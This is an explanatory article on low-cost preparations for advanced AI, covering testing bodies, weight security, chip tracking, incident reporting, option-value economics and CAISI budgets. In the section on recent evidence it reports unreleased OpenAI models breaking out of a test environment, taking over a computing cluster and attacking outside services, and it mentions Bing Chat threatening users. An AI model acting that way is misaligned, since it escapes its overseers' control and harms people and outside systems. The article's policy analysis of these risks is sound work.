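# Low-cost preparations for advanced AI before its risks are proven

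## What a no-regret preparation is, and which ones have been proposed for AI

Low-cost preparations for advanced AI are measures that a government or company can take before anyone knows how dangerous the technology will be. The main candidates are public bodies that can test AI models, safeguards against theft of those models, records of where AI chips go, and records of accidents and near misses. Supporters argue that these are worth having even if the worst fears prove wrong, because they cost little, serve other purposes, or take too long to build in an emergency.

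One such measure was a rule proposed under President Biden by the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls. Companies building the most advanced AI systems would have had to report the results of their internal safety tests and the steps they take to prevent theft of their models. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) estimate the total burden as about five companies each sending one email every few months. The full cost would be higher, because companies must first run the tests and the Bureau must employ people who can interpret the reports, but it would still be small. Even if AI then proved harmless, the government would have learned what the most capable systems can do, which is useful for trade and defence.

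The companies did not object to the rule's basic idea, according to Winter and Bullock, but some conservatives objected to basing it on the Defense Production Act, a law meant for national emergencies. The government dropped the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

### "No regrets" in climate policy

The phrase appeared earlier in the climate debate of around 1990. In January 1989 the US secretary of state, James Baker, told an international panel on climate change that the first steps against warming should be justified on their own merits, the Los Angeles Times reported in *40-Nation Environmental Panel*. *Framework Agreement on Climate Change*, a history by Hecht and Tirpak, two US Environmental Protection Agency officials, quotes Baker as asking for "prudent steps that are already justified on grounds other than climate change". The three steps he named were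 cutting emissions of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, using energy more efficiently, and replanting forests.

President George H. W. Bush took the same position before the panel a year later, praising steps that "make sense on their own merits" (speech text, George H.W. Bush Presidential Library). In July 1991 the White House counsel, C. Boyden Gray, and a co-author named the approach in print. *A "No Regrets" Environmental Policy* (Gray and Rivkin, 1991), published in the journal *Foreign Policy*, set out the administration's proposals. By then "no regrets" was also the US negotiating position in the talks that produced the 1992 UN climate convention. The United States argued that governments should adopt policies useful in their own right, count every greenhouse gas and not only carbon dioxide, and keep any targets voluntary.

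The United States also used the slogan to refuse commitments, offering no-regrets policies when European governments wanted binding targets with dates. After Bush's 1990 speech, Daniel Becker of the Sierra Club was already complaining of "more talk in the speech about economics than about the environment" (Los Angeles Times, *Bush Cautions Against Global Warming Steps That Burden Industry*). In April 1992 the government's own analysts found that existing programmes could bring US emissions in 2000 to within 1.5 to 6 percent of stabilisation. Senior White House officials still opposed a binding commitment because they feared that economic growth or a change in fuel prices would raise emissions and force them to take expensive measures.

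People also disagreed about which steps were free. The President's Council of Economic Advisers put the cost of switching to cleaner energy at between $800 billion and $3.6 trillion by 2100. At about the same time, the Office of Technology Assessment, which worked for Congress, argued that the country could cut its carbon dioxide emissions by roughly 30 percent within 25 years at minimal cost. Whether a measure counts as no-regret depends on whose cost estimate one believes, and the same problem arises in AI policy.

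### The strict sense and the loose one

Strictly, a no-regret measure has benefits that cover its cost even if the feared risk never appears. These benefits, such as the lower fuel bill from an efficient boiler, are called co-benefits. A low-regret measure has a small net cost if the risk never appears but saves a lot if it does.

Let *c* be the cost of a measure, *b* its co-benefits, and *s* the further loss it prevents if the risk appears. The measure is no-regret if *b* is at least as large as *c*. It is low-regret if *b* falls slightly short of *c* but *s* is large, and it is then worth taking if the probability of the risk, multiplied by *s*, exceeds *c* − *b*. For example, a hypothetical measure that costs $10 million, brings $8 million in co-benefits and would prevent $1 billion of damage is worth taking if the probability of the risk is above 0.2 percent. Someone who thinks the risk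 is less likely than that, or doubts that the measure would prevent the damage, can consistently reject it. Neither doubt is a reason to reject a true no-regret measure, because its co-benefits cover its cost whether or not the risk appears.

Most proposed preparations for AI are low-regret, whatever their authors call them. In *What if the timelines are correct?*, Jack Clark (2025), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, called four positions he had argued for "no regret". He meant that they would help whether powerful AI arrived in 2030, 2035 or 2040. That test varies only the arrival date and assumes that AI will be powerful, so it doesn't show whether the money would be well spent if AI never amounts to much. Clark also doubted that the four would be enough if powerful systems came by 2026 or 2027.

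Winter and Bullock take the broadest view of what counts as no-regret. They argue that governments should spend almost without limit on preparing to regulate AI, and the only downside they treat as serious is harm to innovation. Given the stakes, they would accept a 95 percent chance of wasting the money on a given measure, and they concede that most of their proposals would be redundant if AI progress levelled off. The bet is defensible, but taxpayers would have reason to regret the spending if AI turned out to be harmless.

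The most explicit set of conditions comes from a Washington think tank. The Institute for Progress' *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* deals with the possibility that AI systems will take over AI research itself and speed it up sharply. It sets five criteria for any measure that a government adopts now:

1. It targets only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
2. It slows the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speeds it up.
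3. It costs little, or brings clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its risks prove unlikely.
4. It does not put more cautious companies and countries at a systematic disadvantage.
5. It does not create a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse.

Only the third criterion tests for regret, and its "or" makes the test loose, since a cheap measure passes even if it has no co-benefits. The other four guard against side effects, which can outweigh the direct expense. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a summary by Fist, Khan and colleagues for a wider audience, uses the more modest label "low-regret".

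### Four measures and who pays for them

*Evaluation capacity* is the staff, computers and access needed to run evaluations on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. The publicly funded bodies responsible for this testing are the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States, which was the AI Safety Institute until 2025, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) in Britain.

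*Weight security.* A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Developers pay for most of the protection, which also makes work less convenient for their staff. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University wants national security agencies to share their experience of running secure facilities and their intelligence about attackers, so taxpayers would cover some of the cost. As a co-benefit, a company that keeps spies away from its weights will lose fewer trade secrets.

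Compute tracking means keeping a record of who buys the chips used to train and run AI models and, in some proposals, checking where those chips are. Chip makers would carry much of the cost, because they would have to verify who their customers are and build the location check. A public agency would keep the record. If AI proved harmless, the system would still catch chip smugglers, but only people who want export controls would see that as a benefit.

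*Incident recording.* An incident report is a record of harm or near-harm involving an AI system. Some reports come from volunteers or the press, and others from companies legally required to file them. Reporting takes up a company's staff time and embarrasses it, and CSET expects companies to be reluctant because of the embarrassment. The public agency or charity that keeps the records pays to have them read and sorted.

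The case for these measures rests on lead time as well as low cost. Lead time is the gap between deciding to build a capacity and being able to use it. Winter and Bullock point out that recruiting scarce experts, arranging secure testing and drafting flexible legal powers takes years. CSET thinks protecting even a few models' weights from a hostile state's hackers would also take years. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, rejects waiting for full evidence, because the remedies take time to develop. Starting early provides option value, the worth of being able to choose a better response later.

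### What the published lists contain

The lists range from Clark's four actions, given in a few lines, to the Institute for Progress's 23 recommendations in seven areas. An empty cell in the table means that a list omits the measure, but its author may still favour it.

| Measure | Clark | CSET | CNAS | Winter and Bullock | Institute for Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation capacity | Outside testers | Fund and staff CAISI | Fund CAISI and make it lead agency | Fund CAISI, subsidise outside testers | At least $84 million a year for CAISI |
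| Weight security | Invest in securing developers | Share intelligence and expertise | | Voluntary federal standards | Guidelines and a pilot facility |
| Compute tracking | | | | | Register of chip sales, location checks |
| Incident recording | | Disclosure, with a government body for sensitive cases | Review after incidents | Reports to the federal government | Legal duty to report |
| Whistleblower protection | | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
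| Emergency planning | | Homeland Security to lead | Contingency plans and exercises | Reserve corps of experts | Guidelines for sudden jumps in capability |
| Chip plants, power, data centres | Chip plants and power | | | | Power and data centres |
| Tighter export controls | | | | | Chips and chip-making tools |

Evaluation capacity is the only measure on all five lists. Weight security, incident recording and whistleblower protection each appear on four. People often mention compute tracking alongside these measures, but it appears only on the longest list, so the case for calling it an agreed low-regret measure is weaker.

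There is also less agreement than the table suggests, because one heading can cover measures of very different strength. Clark counts deeper investment in the security of AI companies as a no-regret action, but a massive increase in that security as a "regretful" one, because it would make life miserable for the people working there, slow the technology down, and perhaps lead companies to abandon the precautions altogether. The Institute for Progress wants guidelines that would stop the best state-backed hackers, which is closer to the massive increase. Everyone wants more testing, but Clark regards a legal duty to have outsiders test models before release as extremely costly, whereas CNAS would have officials plan for mandatory testing in case voluntary arrangements fail.

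### Items that are hard to call cheap

Tighter export controls are the clearest case. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about ten times as much AI computing power as China, and could have well over a hundred times as much if it closed the gaps in its controls on chips and chip-making machines. The argument is that a larger lead would give American companies time to be careful. But the US government has approved sales of powerful chips to China, including Nvidia's H200, so tightening controls would mean reversing that decision. The government would also have to persuade allies to restrict their own manufacturers, or impose the controls without them. On cost, the Institute replies that chips are scarce, so each one sold to China is one that an American buyer goes without. This argument holds only while the shortage lasts. If AI turned out to be an ordinary technology,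 the United States would have lost trade and annoyed some allies in exchange for whatever commercial advantage the lead had brought.

The Institute recommends building data centres, with guaranteed benefits for communities that agree to them. That may be good policy, but it is contested. By the Institute's own account, a large majority of Americans told Gallup that they oppose an AI data centre in their area, and fourteen states are considering moratoria. People who fear rapid AI progress could also come to regret the additional computing power. The same objection applies to Clark's support for chip plants and electricity generation.

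Even the modest preparations have drawbacks besides the money they require. Winter and Bullock consider the worry that a government with new regulatory powers will use them where they aren't needed. They answer that elected politicians must supervise the agencies, and they deliberately leave expanded emergency powers off their list because a government could turn them against its opponents. Testing and reporting are harder to abuse, though badly drafted rules could make them burdensome too. Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, warns more generally that some proposals look excellent at first but fail when one traces their effects through a concrete scenario.

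The agreement among the five lists should not count for much, because people who start from similar premises and read the same work tend to recommend similar things. All five lists address mainly the US federal government, and most of the authors think AI may soon become far more powerful. The Institute for Progress bases its disclosure proposals partly on CSET's work, and Winter and Bullock discuss an earlier paper that Clark co-wrote. The lists also rest mostly on argument, with little measurement of whether the measures reduce harm. Support from outside this group is more informative, and evaluation capacity has some. The America First Policy Institute, which is close to President Trump, has recommended $50–100 million a year for CAISI, a range that includes the Institute for Progress's figure. This makes it more likely that the measure is politically tolerable, but it does not show whether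 the tests work.

Between the appearance of the earliest of these lists and December 2026, some of the risks stopped being hypothetical, and some of the preparations gained a record of use by which to judge them. According to the Institute for Progress, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment in July 2026, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including the AI company HuggingFace. A month earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that measures which merely keep options open were no longer enough. He had supported such measures for years, but now wanted binding rules, with compulsory testing like that used in aviation.

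## Theory: the value of preparing before the risk is known

Economists have two ways of valuing a precaution before anyone knows whether the danger is real. One compares its cost with the loss it would prevent on average. The other also counts option value, the value of learning more before choosing a response. Some writers on AI policy use option value to argue for early preparation, and others to argue against passing AI laws yet.

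### The break-even rule

The test for a low-regret measure becomes more useful when one splits the loss it prevents into two factors: *L*, the whole loss if the risk appears, and *r*, the share of that loss that the measure avoids. With *k* as the cost, *b* as the co-benefits and *p* as the probability of the risk, the average result is *b* − *k* + *prL*, which is positive when

*p* > (*k* − *b*) / (*rL*)

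For a strict no-regret measure the threshold is zero or below, since *b* is at least as large as *k*.

The Institute for Progress wants $84 million a year for CAISI, or $420 million over five years. Suppose the testing brings $100 million in co-benefits and would avoid $10 billion of damage if the risk appeared, perhaps a tenth of a $100 billion loss. The net cost is then $320 million, so the spending is worthwhile if the probability of the risk is above 3.2 percent ($320 million divided by $10 billion).

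Only the $420 million comes from a budget proposal. The co-benefits are a guess, but setting them to zero raises the threshold only to 4.2 percent. The threshold depends far more on the avoided loss. If testing avoids a tenth as much damage, the threshold is 32 percent, and if it avoids a hundredth as much, the measure can't pay for itself even if the risk is certain. Nobody has measured *r* for a government testing body, and *L* depends on which disaster one has in mind. The probability *p*, which is compared with the threshold, is also a guess.

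The rule also treats the decision as now or never. In practice, a government can often wait and decide after learning more, and the chance to learn is itself valuable.

### Option value

The idea comes from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, criticised the habit of treating uncertain damage as if its size were known. Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year. Both papers dealt with irreversible decisions, such as developing wild land.

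The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, explains the idea with a forest that its owner can either preserve or clear for farming. A preserved forest is worth 320 if it holds something valuable, such as useful genetic material, and 60 if it does not. Clearing it later, once the owner knows which is true, brings 140 in total. If the two outcomes are equally likely, an owner who promises never to clear the forest can expect 190, the average of 320 and 60. An owner who waits will preserve the forest in the good case and clear it in the bad one, and can expect 230, the average of 320 and 140. The extra 40 is the option value of leaving the forest standing for now.

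In general, if *A* and *B* are the uncertain values of the two later choices, the option value is

E[max(*A*, *B*)] − max(E[*A*], E[*B*])

where E means the average over all outcomes. The first term is what someone gets by learning and then choosing, and the second is what they get by choosing first. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, explains why the difference is never negative: better information cannot make a free choice worse on average. But it is zero if nothing new comes to light, or if the information would not change the decision.

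Dixit and Pindyck's *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) applied similar reasoning to companies. A company that builds a factory today gives up the chance to see next year's prices first. It should add the value of that chance to the cost of building, so a factory whose expected revenue only just covers its construction cost is a bad investment. Fisher showed that this result is formally the same as the earlier environmental one.

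In both cases the option already exists and the owner keeps it by doing nothing. Preparing for an AI emergency is different because a government has to pay to create the option. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of companies deciding when to adopt AI, makes the same distinction. In the model, a company that waits stays flexible but learns nothing about using AI in its own business. A company that pays for a small trial gains that knowledge and can still decide later whether to commit.

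### A decision tree for preparation

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that AI proves seriously dangerous, and that if it does, a clear warning comes in time to act. An unprepared government has only a blunt response, such as ordering every AI company to shut down its most advanced models, which costs, say, $50 billion. A prepared government can tell which models are dangerous and restrict only those, which costs $5 billion. Ignoring the danger would cost more than $50 billion, so even the blunt response is worth using. If AI is harmless, neither government does anything.

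| | AI is harmless (probability 0.9) | AI is dangerous (probability 0.1) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprepared government | 0 | 50 | 5 |
| Prepared government | 0 | 5 | 0.5 |

Preparation is worth 4.5, the difference between the two averages, and the government should be willing to pay up to that much for it. The whole gain comes from having a cheaper response, so if the targeted response cost 40, preparation would be worth only 1.

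The result also depends on when the warning arrives. If it arrives after the damage is done, both governments suffer the same loss and the prepared one has wasted its money. If there is a 50 percent chance that it arrives in time, preparation is worth 2.25.

The value of preparing in advance also depends on how early the warning comes. Suppose a capacity takes three years to build and three months to use. With five years' warning, a government can wait and build only if the danger appears, which saves the construction cost nine times out of ten. With one month's warning, even a prepared government acts too late. With one year's warning, a government can use a capacity it already has but cannot build a new one. The longer a capacity takes to build, the more often the warning will come when only a prepared government can act in time. Some preparations can also lengthen the warning. A good testing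 body, for example, might detect a danger months before anyone else, which would make it worth more than the decision tree implies.

Long construction times can also change the usual advice that companies should delay investing when demand is uncertain. *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice* (Bar-Ilan, Sulem and Zanello, 2000) models an electricity company that faces unpredictable demand and loses money when it runs short of power. When a plant took one year to build, more uncertainty made the company wait longer before investing. When a plant took eight years, more uncertainty made it build slightly earlier, though it chose a smaller plant.

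There is little evidence so far on whether governments would get enough warning of an AI emergency. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) wrote scenarios of four kinds: AI-assisted biological attacks, AI-assisted cyberattacks, loss of control over an AI system, and the use of AI to seize power. They judged which government capabilities each scenario would require and whether officials could use them in time. In the great majority of cases, they thought officials could not do so without preparing first. Existing institutions looked better able to cope with biological and cyber attacks than with loss of control or a seizure of power. But the team had rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, none more than twice, and describes the results as illustrative.

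The same pilot exposes a weakness in valuing each measure separately. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities had no substitute, so a gap in any of those 12 would make the response fail. If that is right, a government that buys one cheap measure and neglects the others may get almost nothing for its money. The share *r* then applies to the whole set of measures and cannot be divided neatly among them.

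### The case for waiting

Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, uses option value to argue against new AI laws. In *The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart, 2025), he compares a regulator to a company deciding whether to invest. Lawmakers who act today give up the chance to write a better law once they know where the problems are. He concludes that a new law's benefits should cover its direct cost and this lost flexibility. In his view, AI would still be regulated in the meantime, because the US government already has more than 500 regulations, standards and other documents that bear on it, as well as general powers over consumer protection and product recalls.

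The theory can support either Rinehart or the advocates of preparation, depending on whether acting or waiting is harder to reverse. In *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, Pindyck (2001) explained that money spent on complying with a rule may be unrecoverable, which favours waiting, but environmental damage may also be permanent, which favours acting early.

Pindyck's example is a pollution rule that costs $2 billion. Each ton of accumulated pollution currently does $20 of damage a year. In ten years the figure will be $10 or $30, with equal probability, and the government can adopt the rule now or decide then. An ordinary cost-benefit calculation favours adopting the rule now, with a net gain of $0.5 billion. The answer changes when the government accounts for its ability to wait, as the table (in billions of dollars) shows.

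| Case | Expected saving from waiting | Expected damage from waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution decays by 2 percent a year | 1.330 | 1.243 | Wait |
| Pollution decays by 1 percent a year | 1.330 | 1.492 | Act now |
| Decay of 2 percent, but future damage is $0 or $40 a ton | 1.330 | 0.824 | Wait |

In the second case the pollution lasts longer, so delay does more permanent harm and the government should act. In the third case the average damage is the same as in the first, but the uncertainty is greater. This strengthens the argument for waiting, because waiting spares the government from paying for a rule it would regret if the damage turned out to be zero. Great uncertainty about AI is therefore not enough to justify early action. One has to show that delay would do lasting harm or that a late response would work badly. In Pindyck's model a late rule still stops all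 later pollution, but a government that starts preparing for an AI emergency too late may have no good response.

Detailed AI laws are hard to reverse. Winter and Bullock point out that only 27 bills became law in the United States in 2023, so Congress may take years to correct a mistake. Their example is SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. If the bill had become law, the legislature would have had to pass another bill to change the $100 million threshold.

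A testing body is easier to reverse, since a government can close it. Delay is harder to make up for, because nobody can recall model weights after a thief has copied them, and an agency that starts hiring in the middle of a crisis has lost years when its staff could have been learning. So Rinehart's argument is strong against a detailed rulebook but weak against most of the preparations. He also says that detection matters more than prevention for existential risks, which is a reason to fund testing.

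Waiting creates an option only under certain conditions. According to the OECD chapter, delay is worthless if nobody learns anything from it. A government with no access to AI models or reports of accidents may learn very little. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* adds that a later choice counts as a real option only if the holder has a credible right to act and can limit its losses in the meantime. A legislature that waits without building any expertise may be unable to use the option it thought it was preserving.

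Banning regulation can also remove options. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate removed from a larger bill by 99 votes to 1. Winter and Bullock opposed the moratorium because it would have blocked state laws without replacing them with a federal law, and because it would have been hard to undo. Rinehart's argument about flexibility gives reason to share that concern.

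Moving too early still has drawbacks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists compliance costs that favour large companies over start-ups, obstacles to openly published models, and research that never begins. Nobody can count research that never began, so a comparison based only on measurable drawbacks will underestimate the harm from early regulation. Early spending on testing, staff and monitoring carries less of this risk, because the country would keep useful skills and equipment even if transformative AI did not arrive until 2050.

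### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock call their strategy "radical optionality". Governments should avoid restrictive rules for now and build up their ability to regulate well later. The argument has four premises:

- AI as disruptive as the industrial revolution could arrive within ten years.
- Its abilities, its dangers and the best way to govern it are deeply uncertain.
- A technology with such military importance will need some government oversight.
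- The capacity for that oversight takes years to build.

They do not defend the first premise, and they address readers who already accept it. In a shorter version for the newsletter *AI Frontiers*, Bullock (2026) extends the period to about 15 years and says that even a small chance is enough.

The strategy is "radical" because of how much they would spend. They think a 5 percent chance of some benefit would justify a measure's cost "a thousand times over", given the importance of the technology. Under the break-even rule, a measure with a 5 percent chance of success is worth funding if success would bring more than 20 times its cost. For the $420 million testing programme, success would have to be worth $8.4 billion, which is plausible if the programme could prevent part of a major disaster. To justify the cost a thousand times over, success would have to be worth $8.4 trillion, or more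 than a quarter of a year's US output. A measure could have "some positive impact" on AI policy and be worth far less than that.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, offers a more careful estimate. US agencies typically value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules, so removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person. That is more than the country produces per person in a year. The right amount to spend then depends on how much risk the money removes. Jones's optimality condition is

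*s* / (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Here *s* is the share of national income to spend. Effectiveness is the percentage fall in the risk when spending rises by 1 percent, and the value of life is measured in years of consumption. With cautious inputs of 0.01 for effectiveness, 1 percent for the risk and 180 for the value of life, the right-hand side is 1.8 percent.

In the main case, Jones assumes a 1 percent risk of extinction over ten years, at most half of which money can remove. Spending a full year's national income would remove half of that removable part. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of national income every year for the decade. When Jones varied the assumptions at random, the best spending level averaged above 8 percent, and spending at least 1 percent was worthwhile in most cases. The calculations give no weight to future generations.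 One percent of US output is more than three thousand times the annual budget that the Institute for Progress proposes for CAISI.

That seems to support Winter and Bullock, but in the model the right amount to spend is zero when the risk is low and the available methods of reducing it are poor. For example, if the extinction risk is 0.5 percent and spending a full year's national income would remove only a tenth of the removable part, the right amount is zero by Jones's approximate formula, because even the first dollar would reduce the risk too little to justify spending it.

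Other large estimates also depend on how effective the spending is. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) find that society should give up at least 10 percent of its consumption every year even if the chance of an AI catastrophe is only 1 percent. But their estimate assumes that the spending removes the risk completely, which no existing safety programme can guarantee.

Winter and Bullock are probably right that the sums now under discussion are small compared with the stakes, at least for someone who accepts their first premise. It does not follow that almost any spending is justified. A measure with a 5 percent chance of working competes with others that may have a 50 percent chance, and both pass the break-even rule, which does not rank them. Ranking matters because governments have limited political support and few AI experts. Winter and Bullock restrict their claim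 to realistic measures that seem likely to do more good than harm, but judging whether a measure meets that condition requires evidence about the measure itself as well as the size of the stakes.

### Evidence first, or rules that produce evidence

When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he said that California's approach to AI had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) replies that this demand can prevent the evidence from appearing. AI companies hold much of the relevant information and decide what to publish. In February 2023, for example, users found that Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened them. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on what had caused them. Lawyers also commonly advise companies not to write down dangers, because a court might later see what they wrote.

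A good safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine successful flights before it exploded in 1986, and anyone who wanted clear evidence of harm before acting would have had to wait for the explosion. Casper and colleagues think the earlier successes made engineers more willing to overlook warnings.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how developers go about their work. In food regulation, banning an ingredient would be a substantive rule, and requiring a nutrition label would be a process rule. They accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these produce the missing information. They list 15 goals, including a register of advanced models, outside risk assessments,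 incident reports, descriptions of security measures and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, in February 2025 the European Union fully met nine of the goals, while the United States and Britain each met only one, by having a public AI institute. California and New York have since required developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety policies.

Supporters of evidence-based policy differ in what they ask for. Rishi Bommasani, Fei-Fei Li and 15 co-authors, whose article Casper and colleagues criticise, want strong evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. They also call for a register, testing, incident reporting and monitoring, but do not say how regulators should bring these about. Their position is compatible with most process rules, so the practical disagreement is over whether companies should have to take part.

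Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, goes further in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024). He wants governments to rely on existing law until they understand the marginal risk of AI, meaning the danger it adds beyond that of ordinary computer systems. He points to earlier false alarms. Many people thought OpenAI's GPT-2 was too dangerous to release, yet companies later released far stronger models with little effect on security threats. Many also expected faked videos to sway the 2024 US presidential election, but Casado found no meaningful example.

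Those cases are good reasons to distrust confident predictions of harm, but weaker reasons to avoid collecting information, because measuring marginal risk requires access to the models and records of what goes wrong. The evidence has also changed since Casado wrote. By April 2026, Winter and Bullock could cite Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, many of them critical. They think releasing such a model without warning could have done serious harm and would probably have been legal.

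The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their book *AI Snake Oil* that estimates of the risk from human-level AI mean little because there are no past cases from which to calculate them. In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, Tokson (2024) answers that governments often act on risks they can only roughly estimate, such as pandemics. He recommends the maximin rule, choosing the policy with the least bad worst case, and concludes that governments should regulate AI now.

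Maximin clearly favors regulation only if regulation has the better worst case. Winter and Bullock doubt that it does, because restrictions might prevent AI from averting a war or pandemic, and authoritarian states would probably continue their own research. But funding a testing body doesn't require settling that dispute. If the body is cheap and has some other benefits, it can be worthwhile across a wide range of probabilities of harm, and its work may narrow that range.

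Casper and colleagues make the stronger argument about process rules, although they understate the burden. They call the downside of a registration rule "practically negligible", since at worst some companies would fill in forms unnecessarily. That is reasonable for a register, but less so for compulsory outside assessments, which require skilled staff and access to confidential systems. They reply that leading companies have already promised to do much of this work. A harder problem is that companies may file documents that reveal little. The proposed remedy is to let courts compare a company's documents with those of its competitors, but none of the seven jurisdictions in their survey had adopted it.

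### The danger of misuse

The decision tree above can also be used to estimate the harm from governments using new powers needlessly. If preparation creates a 10 percent chance that the government will use the blunt response even though AI is harmless, the average cost is 0.9 × 0.1 × 50 = 4.5, which cancels the entire gain. If preparation also costs 1, a misuse probability of about 8 percent is enough to make preparing a mistake.

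If the government misuses the targeted response instead, a 10 percent chance of misuse reduces the expected gain by 0.9 × 0.1 × 5 = 0.45, and most of the gain remains. A public scare could also push an unprepared government into using the blunt response, so only the additional risk created by preparation should count against the measure. Preparation might even reduce the risk of overreaction by giving officials evidence that a scare is unfounded.

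Winter and Bullock rely on both supervision by elected politicians and the modesty of their proposals, most of which provide information and staff and do not give officials power to stop a company's work. Bullock adds that companies may also benefit, because if the public suddenly demands regulation, they will be better off with a government that can aim its rules at specific problems.

This is a good defence of testing bodies and incident records. Their staff can misjudge a model or leak a company's secrets, but they cannot shut down an industry on their own authority. Mengesha and colleagues reached a similar result. When they counted only capabilities whose use would burden nobody except the state, coordination within government and joint action with other countries still ranked near the top, though this comes from the same small pilot.

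The defence is weaker for powers to compel or prohibit. Winter and Bullock rely partly on the White House to restrain agencies, yet their main example of abuse comes from the executive branch. They describe the Department of War appearing to use powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish Anthropic over a contract dispute. White House supervision offers little protection when the president supports the abuse, so courts and Congress would have to provide the check. A cautious government could build testing capacity now and leave stronger powers to later legislation.

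### Missing inputs

The decision tree requires people to list what might go wrong and give each outcome a probability. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) doubt that anyone can do this for advanced AI. Analysts may not have imagined the most serious harms from AI, whereas doctors testing a new medicine know what liver damage looks like and need to find out how often the drug causes it. Analysts also tend to judge future risks by the worst events they have already seen.

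To reduce the problem, Carpenter and colleagues propose that one group write detailed accounts of possible disasters and a separate group of insurance specialists estimate how likely each is and what it would cost. US insurers already do part of this for terrorism. In 2024 a federal programme asked them to estimate their losses from a hypothetical bomb that spread radioactive caesium across part of Atlanta. Repeating the exercise for AI would expand the list of known dangers, though it would still miss any that nobody had imagined. It might also temper exaggerated fears, because specialists would have to estimate the likelihood and cost of each scenario.

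Better scenarios would help researchers estimate *p* and *L*, but would help less with *r*, the share of the loss that a measure avoids. To estimate *r*, researchers need to know whether testers find dangerous abilities before release, whether security measures stop capable thieves, and whether officials act on the warnings they receive.

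## Cost estimates and budgets: the capacity to evaluate AI models

Evaluation capacity has the most detailed cost estimates of the four main measures. CNAS calculated that CAISI would need $59.2 million a year to do the work the government has given it. The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimated up to $84 million. Congress has so far provided at most $10 million a year. Britain plans to spend £60 million a year on AISI.

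### How a government body tests a model

Neither CAISI nor AISI can legally force a company to hand over a model, so they must first negotiate permission to test it, ideally before its release. The terms matter a lot, because testers who can use only the public version, with its safeguards on, learn less about what a thief could do with the weights.

The testers then turn a general worry into tasks with measurable results. For example, to find out whether a model could help attackers break into computer networks, they might build a practice network and see how far the model gets. Some tests require knowledge that few AI specialists have. For those involving chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, IFP expects CAISI to work with the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security, which already employ experts in those fields.

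Much of a model's performance on a test depends on its scaffolding, the software that lets it use tools, keep notes and try again after a mistake. A dangerous model can look harmless with poor scaffolding, so testers have to try several setups. They also read hundreds of pages of the model's written reasoning, because a score alone can mislead. The model may have found an answer by trying every possibility, or failed because the question was faulty.

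Finally, the testers report to the developer, which can fix weaknesses before release, and to the officials who decide how to respond. CAISI also has to write technical standards, compare American models with Chinese ones and represent the United States in international standards bodies.

The lead time is long partly because experts are scarce and partly because some tests use secret information about weapons. Those tests require staff with security clearances, as well as rooms and computers approved for classified material. In November 2025, CNAS still described CAISI as building capacity, two years after the government had founded its predecessor.

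Companies also need to trust the testers with commercial secrets. Such cooperation can be fragile. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that investigated major computer break-ins, relied on companies to volunteer information and had no power to compel them. When it began to investigate Chinese intrusions into American telephone networks, companies became reluctant to share information. By early 2025 the Trump administration had dismissed the board's members, after only three completed investigations.

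### What a well-equipped CAISI would cost

The CNAS estimate starts with 100 employees. Thirty-five would study particular dangers: ten would work on cyberattacks, ten on biology, ten on Chinese Communist Party influence in models and five on other foreign threats. Another 20 would be general evaluators and AI scientists. The remaining 45 would be ten information security specialists, ten people to deal with companies and other governments, ten in operations and legal work, five leaders and ten others.

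Each employee would earn $190,000, close to the top of the ordinary federal pay scale. CNAS adds 30 percent for benefits such as insurance and pensions, and 50 percent for overhead, which brings the cost to $342,000 a person and $34.2 million for all 100 employees. Contracts, grants, events and travel would cost another $20 million, and computing would cost $5 million.

IFP listed every task given to CAISI in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 and in the Commerce Department's announcement of the centre's new role, then estimated how many people each task would take. It checked its estimates with members of leading evaluation organisations and against staffing at AISI. It assumed a salary of $195,200 and multiplied it by 1.8 to cover benefits and running costs, for a total of about $351,000 per person.

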